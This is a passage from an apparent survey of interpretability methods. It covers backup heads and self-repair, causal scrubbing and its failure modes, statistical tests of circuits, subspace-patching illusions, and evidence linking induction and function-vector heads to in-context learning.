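A single ablation can't separate these accounts, so they varied the signal gradually. They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, and found one or two core neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to a series of values $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ the value it takes on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at 0 the midpoint. A backup that switches on should contribute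 nothing new until the signal falls below some level. A standing counterweight should respond in proportion:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and $\gamma$ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and $-1$ predicted the responses at $\pm\tfrac{1}{2}$ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the two-name sentences also followed the formula, and all seven had negative slopes.

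This is good evidence against a sharp switch, at least on these tasks. It is weaker evidence against backups in general, because the later head in the worked example, which writes $1-r$, would also produce a straight line with a negative slope. That head differs from a counterweight because its contribution in the intact model is zero rather than negative. Some of the neurons clearly do oppose the verdict in the intact model. One in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin of the correct answer by 2.1 there and raised it by 3.9 once the core signal was reversed far enough. But Ahmad and colleagues define counterweights by slope alone, so the term can also cover a component that is inactive in the intact model and gradually contributes more as the core signal weakens. They also chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so their results don't show that one rule explains the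 noisy repair that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

### Finding hidden parts, and what it costs

Tests that can reveal redundant or self-repairing parts differ greatly in how much compute they need. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives the following numbers of ablation conditions to run on the test texts.

| Test | Conditions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each head alone | 144 | Misses heads that others can replace |
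| Keep each head alone | 144 | Misses heads that work only in combination |
| Remove a known group of three, then each other head | 284 | Requires knowing the group |
| Remove every pair | 10,296 | Misses larger redundant groups |
| Remove every subset | about $2 \times 10^{43}$ | Impossible |

Keeping only one head active worked well for Singh and colleagues because all the candidate heads were in the same layer. In a deeper model, removing everything else changes the remaining head's input, so that head may stop performing its usual function or perform a new one.

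Gong and colleagues start from a known group of heads. They measure how much each remaining head matters in the intact model, and again after removing the group. Heads whose importance grows are candidate backups. The comparison is necessary because, as they prove, a completely dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure computed for single heads in the intact model. In the self-repairing example above, the later head writes nothing in the intact model, and removing it changes nothing.

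Starting from the three name movers, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the list of backups came from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which also found them by removing the name movers, so the two methods may miss some of the same backups.

Testing every subset is possible only for small groups of heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* calls a circuit complete if it and the full model perform similarly after researchers remove any subset of the circuit from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads revealed little difference between the circuit and the model, but a search for the worst cases found subsets whose removal produced a gap of up to 87% of the original logit difference.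 Even with its eight backup heads, the circuit left out parts that the model could use.

Testing every subset of a group of neurons doesn't help if the ablation itself is misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons. In one experiment, zeroing a group in Qwen3-0.6B lowered the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, and the neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other questions had almost no effect, so there was no evidence that they carried anything specific to the question.

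A larger ablation is also more likely to damage functions unrelated to the one under study. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small still completed the two-name sentences well when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but failed when all of these layers were removed. The layers may compensate for one another, or removing them all may leave the model too damaged to do much.

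One control is to remove other groups of heads whose removal hurts the task as much. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. When they removed these sets instead, their method did no better than chance at finding the backups. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

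When researchers remove a group of heads, they can also limit which paths through the model the removal affects. When Singh and colleagues removed all three previous-token heads but kept the induction heads' attention patterns, accuracy stayed at 99.85%. When they kept the values and let the attention change, it fell to 69.87%. The damage therefore came from the induction heads no longer attending to the right tokens, as expected from the induction circuit. Accuracy was still above the 50% expected from guessing, so these three heads may not be the only source of information about where to attend.

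## Tests that a false explanation can pass

Removing a head or cutting a connection tests one claim, but an explanation usually contains several. In the standard account of an induction head, the keys come from a previous-token head, the queries from the current token, and the values from the token to be copied. The account also implies that nothing else in the model matters to the head. Even if each claim is roughly right, the whole account could be badly wrong, because small errors can compound. Some methods therefore test a complete explanation at once. A true explanation should pass these tests, but some false ones also pass.

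### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, developed at Redwood Research, applies the idea behind path patching to a whole hypothesis. It scrambles everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still performs as well.

1. Draw the hypothesis as a graph. Each node stands for a part of the model and describes what that part computes. An arrow between two nodes means that one part's output matters to the other.
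2. Choose a text on which to test the model.
3. Wherever the graph has no arrow, replace the information passing between the two parts with information from a randomly chosen text.
4. Wherever there is an arrow, replace the activation with one from another text on which the node has the same value. If a node computes only whether a number is greater than 3, the activation for 5 may be swapped with the one for 8, but not with the one for 2.
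5. Run the model with all these replacements, record its loss, and repeat for many texts.

If the hypothesis is true, the replacements should leave the average loss unchanged. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is the loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when the component under study processes an unrelated text. The score is 100% if the scrubbed model does as well as the intact one. It can also be negative or exceed 100%.

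### What induction heads in a small model read

Redwood Research tried the method on a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers used attention patterns to pick out one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to predict the next token better than word-pair statistics do. The loss was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when the induction heads processed a different text. The hypotheses had to account for this difference of 0.053.

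The first hypothesis was the textbook circuit. It also specified that the previous-token head passes on only the preceding token, and that its attention doesn't depend on the text. Tested separately, the claim about the values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about the keys 79%, and the claim about the queries 51%. Together they recovered only 35%. The researchers weren't surprised, and some members of Olsson's team had guessed scores in roughly the right range.

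The claim about the keys scored much higher than the whole account. In this model, a single previous-token head can supply most of what the keys need. But the experiment scrambled the other heads and left that one in place, so it doesn't show how well the model would do without that head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported lower scores for a model of the same design (53% for the keys and 28% for the whole circuit), but they used a stricter measure and tested on web text in general.

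The researchers then revised the hypothesis five times.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, with attention that ignores the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Keys and queries also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
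| Instead, three of these heads act on the queries as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous-token head's attention also differs at certain tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first revision helped because most first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads' weights are probably adapted to this change. The second revision allowed for matches on several tokens. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so after a second "D" and "urs", an induction head can match both tokens before predicting "ley".

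The next two revisions dealt with a problem in the test. Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. All copies have the same embedding, so the output is the same as if the heads attended only to the current token. But the copies are in different places in different texts, so using the attention pattern from another text makes these heads attend to the wrong tokens. The earlier hypotheses had scored lower because of this, even though the exact pattern made little difference. The last revision accounts for the previous-token head not always attending to the previous token. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I".

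A higher score does not always mean a better explanation. The hypothesis with the highest score, 91%, specifies the least about how the four unrestricted heads work, and the researchers preferred a more specific one that scored 86%. A hypothesis on which every detail of the model matters would score 100% automatically, because it permits no replacements.

The last revision raised the score from 86% to 89%, although the researchers acknowledged that it was partly wrong. The revision treats all the unusual tokens as interchangeable, but the head attends two tokens back after "a" and not at a full stop. The researchers also used the scores to guide their revisions, which partly accounts for the final 89%. The experiments are good evidence that these induction heads use several first-layer heads and a few recent tokens, but weaker evidence for each detail of the final account.

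### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can get a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with small artificial programs whose workings are known. One program receives a list of numbers, the last of which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. It should return their sum, but its answer is always 2 too high.

Suppose someone falsely claims that the program ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing assumes the claim is true and replaces the last number with a random one.

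| Original last number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though half of the replacements change the program's output. A replacement can reduce the error only because the program was already making one. Language models always have some loss on ordinary text, so their errors could cancel in the same way. *Practical Pitfalls* makes no claim about how often this happens in trained networks.

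Comparing the errors case by case, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do, would reveal the problem, because the errors change by 0, 0, 2 and 2, an average of 1. Picking the most damaging replacement that the hypothesis permits would also help. If the replacement is always 1, the errors are 2 and 4, and the average error rises to 3.

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls*, readers disagreed about whether the average loss is the wrong measure. One argued that the average may be what researchers want to explain, and that comparing individual outputs would penalise an explanation for leaving out random noise. Another replied that a process with no net effect on the test texts could matter a lot on other texts. For claims about mechanisms, the second reader seems right, because the program uses the last number whether or not this changes the average loss.

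One of the developers of causal scrubbing commented that the method is best understood as deriving one demanding prediction from a hypothesis. If the prediction fails, that counts against the hypothesis, but a true prediction can also follow from a false hypothesis.

### The same function by different steps

A hypothesis can also pass because it is too vague to distinguish between mechanisms. Suppose a network adds four digits by computing $(a+b)+(c+d)$, and the hypothesis has a single node labelled "sum". For the digits 1, 2, 3, 4, the node's value is 10, so scrubbing may replace the whole computation with the one for 4, 4, 1, 1, which also gives 10. The output stays the same, but it would also stay the same if the network computed $(a+c)+(b+d)$, so passing the test is no evidence about which pairs the network adds first.

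A more detailed hypothesis can fail. Suppose the hypothesis is that a part computes $a+c$, when it really computes $a+b$. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, scrubbing may replace this part's activation with the one from 4, 4, 0, 1, because $a+c$ is 4 for both lists. But $a+b$ is 3 for the first list and 8 for the second. If the rest of the computation still contributes $3+4$, the output becomes 15 instead of 10, so the hypothesis fails.

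*Practical Pitfalls* tested a program that adds four digits against 24 hypotheses, one for each order in which the digits could be added. Hypotheses that amount to the same calculation as the program had essentially no error, and the error grew with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis.

An explanation of induction with a single node labelled "continues repeated sequences" would pass the test whether the model uses a previous-token head or pointer arithmetic. Hypotheses that treat keys, queries and values separately can distinguish the two. Even then, the test compares behaviour only on the chosen texts, and two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour on those texts may differ on others.

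### Statistical tests of whole circuits

A score such as 89% does not show how good a circuit should be, or whether a weaker result could be due to chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets three idealised standards and tests circuits against them. The paper defines a circuit as a set of connections between components, without describing what the connections carry. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit meets the standard, so a circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis.

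**Equivalence.** The circuit alone should do as well as the whole model. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score on an input minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

$$\left|\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

which means that the circuit beats the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

The independence test checks that the model has no information about the task once the circuit is removed. The null hypothesis is that the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the intact model's scores. If the remaining model still did better on inputs where the intact model scores well, the circuit would be incomplete.

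The **minimality** test checks whether every connection in the circuit matters. To estimate the effect of removing a useless connection, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new connections at a time. The null hypothesis is that removing a connection from the original circuit has a larger effect than removing at least 90% of these useless ones. A circuit fails if this hypothesis is rejected for even one of its connections, after correcting for multiple tests.

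The tests covered two circuits built into models with Tracr and four from trained models. Two of the four are the induction circuit of a two-layer, attention-only model and GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences with two names. The other two are the greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

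| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | identical by design | passes | passes | passes |
| Induction | 3% | fails | passes ($p = 0.669$) | passes |
| Two names | 24% | fails | fails ($p = 0.01$) | fails |
| Greater-than | 7% | fails | fails ($p < 0.001$) | fails |
| Docstring | 10% | fails | fails ($p = 0.01$) | unclear |

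The docstring entry is unclear because the circuit counts as minimal in the paper's main results, but fewer than half of its connections have a significant effect according to the appendix.

The induction circuit came closest to the ideal but failed the equivalence test, because the full model gave the correct token a higher probability than the circuit did on about 97% of inputs. The paper suggests that circuits may do worse because they are a small part of the model. The rest of the model could slightly improve almost every prediction, for instance by using general statistics of the language, even if it could not perform induction.

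The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outperforms the full model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that was only slightly worse on every input would fail. Errors can also cancel here, since a circuit that was much better on half of the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass.

Passing the independence test is fairly weak evidence, because it only means the researchers did not detect a dependence. They used 40 sequences of 300 tokens for induction and did not measure how often the test would miss a real dependence. Zeroing the circuit's connections might also have damaged the rest of the model so badly that its scores no longer reflected anything it could normally do.

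The researchers also compared the circuits with random ones. For each of the four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing activations throughout the model with those from altered texts did less harm than replacing only the circuit's activations. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros instead, so the researchers warn against judging a circuit only by how much harm removing it does. They could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and a fifth of the two-name circuit's without making either circuit less faithful.

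None of these tests checks what information a connection carries. A circuit could pass all three even if researchers were wrong about what the previous-token head sends to the induction head's keys.

### Patching a direction that the model does not use

Information in a network often corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations rather than to a single neuron. Researchers can patch just one direction. If a layer's activations are $a$ on text A and $b$ on text B, and $v$ is a vector of length 1, patching from A into B along $v$ gives

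$$b' = b + \big((a-b)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the model can then give text A's answer even if it doesn't normally use this direction to choose the answer.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 on text A and −1 on text B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on both texts, but later layers do use it, and a positive value would make the model give A's answer. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Neither determines the answer in the intact model. Let $v$ be the diagonal, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$.

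| What the patch copies from A into B | Activations on B after the patch | Second neuron active? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | no |
| First neuron | (1, 0) | no |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | no |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | no |
| Only the diagonal direction | (0, 1) | yes |

The diagonal patch changes the answer because it uses the difference between the texts in the first neuron to change the second neuron's activation. Neither text produces the activations (0, 1). The patch acts through a route that the model doesn't use on these texts, so its success is not evidence that the route explains the model's normal behaviour.

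Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentences with two names. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the other name. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which *Interpretability in the Wild* had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer. They then repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that later components ignore. For the residual stream, they removed the part that the name movers' queries ignore.

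| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The figures are the average reduction in the logit difference between the two names. At 100% the two logits are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name tends to have the higher logit. In the MLP, patching one direction had a large effect, but patching the full activation slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the right name. Most of the effect also disappeared when the patch left out the part of the direction that could not affect any later component. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. This contrast is good evidence that the intact model carries the signal in the residual stream and makes little use of the MLP direction.

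Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to be common. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of their activity do not affect later layers. That leaves many disconnected directions to combine with a dormant one. The researchers found a direction with a stronger effect than the original even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

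In a model with an MLP layer between the previous-token head and the induction head, patching a direction in that layer might redirect the induction head even if the layer normally plays no part in induction. Patching the layer's entire activation would be a useful control.

### The reply to the illusion argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, responded two months later in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They objected to the test for illusions, the experiments and the word "illusion".

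Their main objection uses a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, its three neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$. The network outputs twice the second neuron plus the third, so the output equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as the direction that carries the signal. Patching that neuron from input 5 into input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching the first two neurons along the diagonal instead changes their values from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2, which also gives an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

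Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third neuron. They removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, repeated the patch, and got 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remained, so the test would classify even the accepted direction as an illusion.

This result depends on Wu and colleagues not rescaling the vector, which is shorter than 1 after part of the direction is removed. The original definition of a patch requires a vector of length 1. With that length, the output is 5 again, so the third neuron passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, but the arithmetic shows that it makes the loss smaller.

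Even with rescaling, the test can't identify the illusory direction in this network, because the diagonal direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the accepted direction does. The network's output depends on only one direction, so both candidates reduce to that direction once the ignored part is removed. An MLP layer in GPT-2 has hundreds of directions that later layers can read, so the test is more informative there.

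Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP patch had an effect worth explaining. It reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that a patch can halve a small preference without changing any answer, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. This is a reasonable defence of using the logit difference, but it does not show that this MLP contributes in the intact model.

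Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model replace one fact with another, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may do no more than produce one particular answer and should have been tested on other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the two-name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

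The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the two-name experiment, patching a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the intended answer about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the MLP. They concluded that the MLP's activations carry hardly any information about the names' positions.

Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues disagree about how to interpret a direction that has an effect only when researchers patch it separately. Wu and colleagues see it as a real fact about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their results allow a similar reading, in which the layer contains two signals that normally cancel. In the two-neuron example, let $s$ be the sum of the neurons and $d$ the first minus the second. The second neuron is then $(s-d)/2$. Both $s$ and $d$ are 1 on text A and −1 on text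 B, so their contributions to the second neuron always cancel. The diagonal patch changes $s$ but not $d$, so they no longer cancel.

"One disconnected and one dormant direction" and "two signals that cancel" describe the same activations and imply the same result for every patch, so more patching cannot decide between them. Makelov and colleagues prefer the first description because misleading directions appear even with random weights, and because it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating heads contained signals that cancelled almost exactly. They concede that their argument also depends on treating heads and MLP layers as the natural units of explanation. If researchers could freely mix activations from different components, it would be much harder to say which directions are illusory.

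## Appearing together in training: induction heads and in-context learning

Researchers use ablation and patching to test a model after training. They can also save copies of the model while it trains and check which abilities appear at the same time as its induction heads. Such timing suggests, but does not prove, that the induction heads produce the ability. Olsson and colleagues made the best-known argument of this kind, that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in large transformers.

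They also suggested that heads with a similar mechanism could go beyond literal copying and complete patterns approximately, by finding something similar to the current token earlier in the text and predicting something similar to what followed it.

Their measure of in-context learning is the fall in loss from the 50th token to the 500th:

$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_t$ is the average loss on token $t$. (They subtract in the opposite order, so their scores are negative.)

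### An abrupt change early in training

In models with at least two layers, $S$ stays below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) at first, then rises to roughly 0.4 nats between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training tokens. After that it hardly changes. At a score of 0.4, the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$.

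Prefix-matching scores rise sharply in the same window. The loss curve also has a bump there, the only part of training where it doesn't flatten steadily. None of this happens in one-layer models.

Predictions on single tokens also change as induction would change them. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model gets better at completing "Dursleys" when the word has already appeared. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying explains this second change, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

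The timing is much less precise for large models than for small ones. Olsson and colleagues had 200 snapshots for the small models but only about 15 of each large model, each taken after twice as many training steps as the one before. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so one change could have come well before the other without the snapshots showing it. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that seemed to trigger the transition, although the small models' learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with their transition at about 1 to 3 billion. Training some small models on a different dataset gave the same pattern.

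### The six arguments

Olsson and colleagues give six arguments that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning, as measured by $S$, and rate how well each one supports that claim. The first is that both changes appear in the same window.

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the rise in $S$ appear together | medium | medium |
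| Smearing the keys shifts both changes together | medium | weak |
| Removing induction heads lowers $S$ | strong | no ablations |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | not rated | plausibility only |
| The known mechanism should improve later predictions | weak | not rated |
| Small and large models look alike on the same measurements | not rated | analogy only |

The best evidence comes from the ablations, which showed that in small attention-only models, almost all of $S$ came from the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Olsson and colleagues are less confident about small models with MLP layers, where part of $S$ could come from interactions between attention and MLP layers. They removed heads one at a time, which can miss redundant ones.

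Two results did not fit the pattern, and Olsson and colleagues list both as unexplained. In a six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had an effect similar to reversing the whole transition. In a six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads changed $S$ in the opposite direction from the others.

For the fourth argument, they looked for induction heads that do more than copy. One head in their 13-billion-parameter model scores 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. They gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the same category, often with different words. So one head can both copy random tokens and match abstract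 categories. A few such examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

For large models, then, the case rests mostly on timing and on their resemblance to small models. Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for these models correlational and warn that it could be confounded.

### A shared cause

The main rival explanation, which Olsson and colleagues raise themselves, is that the model may be learning to compose layers in this window, so that later heads can use what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. An induction head needs this ability because it reads the previous-token head's output, but many other mechanisms could need it too. If they all form at once, induction heads would appear just as $S$ rises, even if other heads caused most of the rise. This is more plausible in large models, which have more heads available for other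 mechanisms.

Finding the same coincidence in more models does little to decide between these explanations, since both predict it. The experiment with smeared keys is more informative. $S$ rose even in a one-layer model, so the rise doesn't require composition between attention layers if the keys contain the previous token. The ablations in small models are also evidence against the shared cause. Neither result excludes it in large models, where composition could allow mechanisms that small models lack the capacity for.

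Another possibility is that $S$ mostly measures copying, since ordinary text repeats names and phrases, and a token late in the text has more earlier text to repeat. Induction heads would then produce the rise, but the rise would not be evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, and they measure it by accuracy. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". An induction head that copied what followed an earlier colon would produce "Athens" or "Beijing" instead.

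Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings and chose the loss-based one because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of tasks. They expected it to correlate with few-shot ability on average. But after the transition, $S$ is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Most of the larger model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so $S$ misses it by comparing the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th.

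The mechanism could also change while $S$ stays constant. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, and reducing it further from a lower starting point is probably harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the moment of the transition than for the end of training.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both measures in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as "give the capital". Adding this output to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

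They found function-vector heads with an earlier method by Todd and colleagues, which is a form of activation patching:

1. Average the output of head $a$ over many correct prompts for a task $t$. Call the average $\bar a^{\,t}$.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task. Call the result $\tilde p$.
3. Run the model on $\tilde p$, replace the head's output with $\bar a^{\,t}$, and measure how much this helps the correct answer $y$.

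$$S_{\mathrm{FV}}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the answer $y$. The final score averages over tasks and prompts.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score did not overlap with the top 2% of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

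Because of this correlation, ablating the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first found that ablating induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads, but less than ablating function-vector heads. They then repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still hurt it a lot.

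On the loss-based measure, however, removing induction heads lowered $S$ more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Which heads seem to drive in-context learning therefore depends on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt think most of their disagreement with earlier work comes from this difference, the correlation between the scores, and the small size of some models in earlier studies. In their own smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

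The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. We would therefore expect heads with high function-vector scores to matter for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt chose and tested the heads on different tasks, which guards against luck with particular tasks but not against this bias.

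Redundancy is another problem. The ablation of induction heads left in place function-vector heads that mostly had fairly high induction scores too, and some of these could have taken over their role. The null result shows that large models can do few-shot tasks without most of their specialised induction heads, but not that they make no use of induction.

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked both kinds of head during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then declined, while no induction head began as a function-vector head. They suggest that induction may be a simple mechanism that helps the model learn a better one. They also consider that some heads may do both jobs, in which case their induction scores would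 fall only because their attention becomes more varied.

The stepping-stone idea is again inferred from timing. A head might change from one role to the other because the first role prepared it for the second, or because both roles suit a head in that layer with those initial weights. Yin and Steinhardt say that removing induction heads during training would test this better.

### Models that grow or loop

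In October 2026, Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the ablations on three models they had trained on the same 100 billion tokens (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*). The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The second began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating its middle four, and the copies then trained independently. The third was a looped model with 28 distinct layers. It applies a block of eight of them twice in each run, so it also performs 36 layers of computation.

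In all three models, despite their quite different structures, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads harmed $S$ more. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, so those two models rely more on induction heads.

Kapl and colleagues also measured how much removing 9% of the heads increased the loss at each position in the text. The increase from removing function-vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. Late in the text, removing induction heads raised the loss more than removing function-vector heads did in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model.

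The looped model shows how $S$ can mislead. Its loss fell more than the ordinary model's between the early and late parts of a text, so it appears to learn more from context, but its loss at the end was still higher than the ordinary model's. For example, if one model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 and another's from 3.3 to 2.8, the second has the higher $S$ (0.5 against 0.4) although it predicts worse at both positions.

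Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from two heads that were already strong in the original four-layer model, before the first duplication. But growing a model changes far more than its induction heads, so the comparison can't isolate their effect on few-shot performance. Kapl and colleagues trained each of these models only once, so differences between them may partly reflect chance. Their ablations use Yin and Steinhardt's method, so they share its weaknesses.

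### Training without a reward for copying

These ablations all use trained models, so they can't show whether a model must form induction heads before it can learn few-shot tasks. Researchers have to intervene during training to test that.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, did so with a method called HAPAX. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. During training, they leave a token out of the loss if copying would have predicted it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the set of masked positions is

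$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j \,\}$$

and the loss is the average over the set $\mathcal{U}$ of remaining positions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A position is masked, in other words, if its token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair. The model still receives every token as input. In the text A B C A B A D, the rule works like this:

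| Position | Token | What induction would predict | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | nothing | yes |
| 5 | B | B | no |
| 6 | A | C | yes |
| 7 | D | B | yes |

The rule excludes from the loss every case in which induction is right but keeps the cases in which it is wrong. At the remaining positions, a token that has already followed the current one is never the correct answer, so the model can lower its loss by learning to avoid such tokens. The rule therefore penalizes copying as well as removing the reward for it, and this side effect matters for some of the results.

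Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from scratch, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both used the Pythia settings and the same 41.7 billion tokens of text. For the HAPAX model, the rule masked 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%. The large share of ordinary text that can be predicted by copying also helps explain why the overall loss drops visibly when induction heads form.

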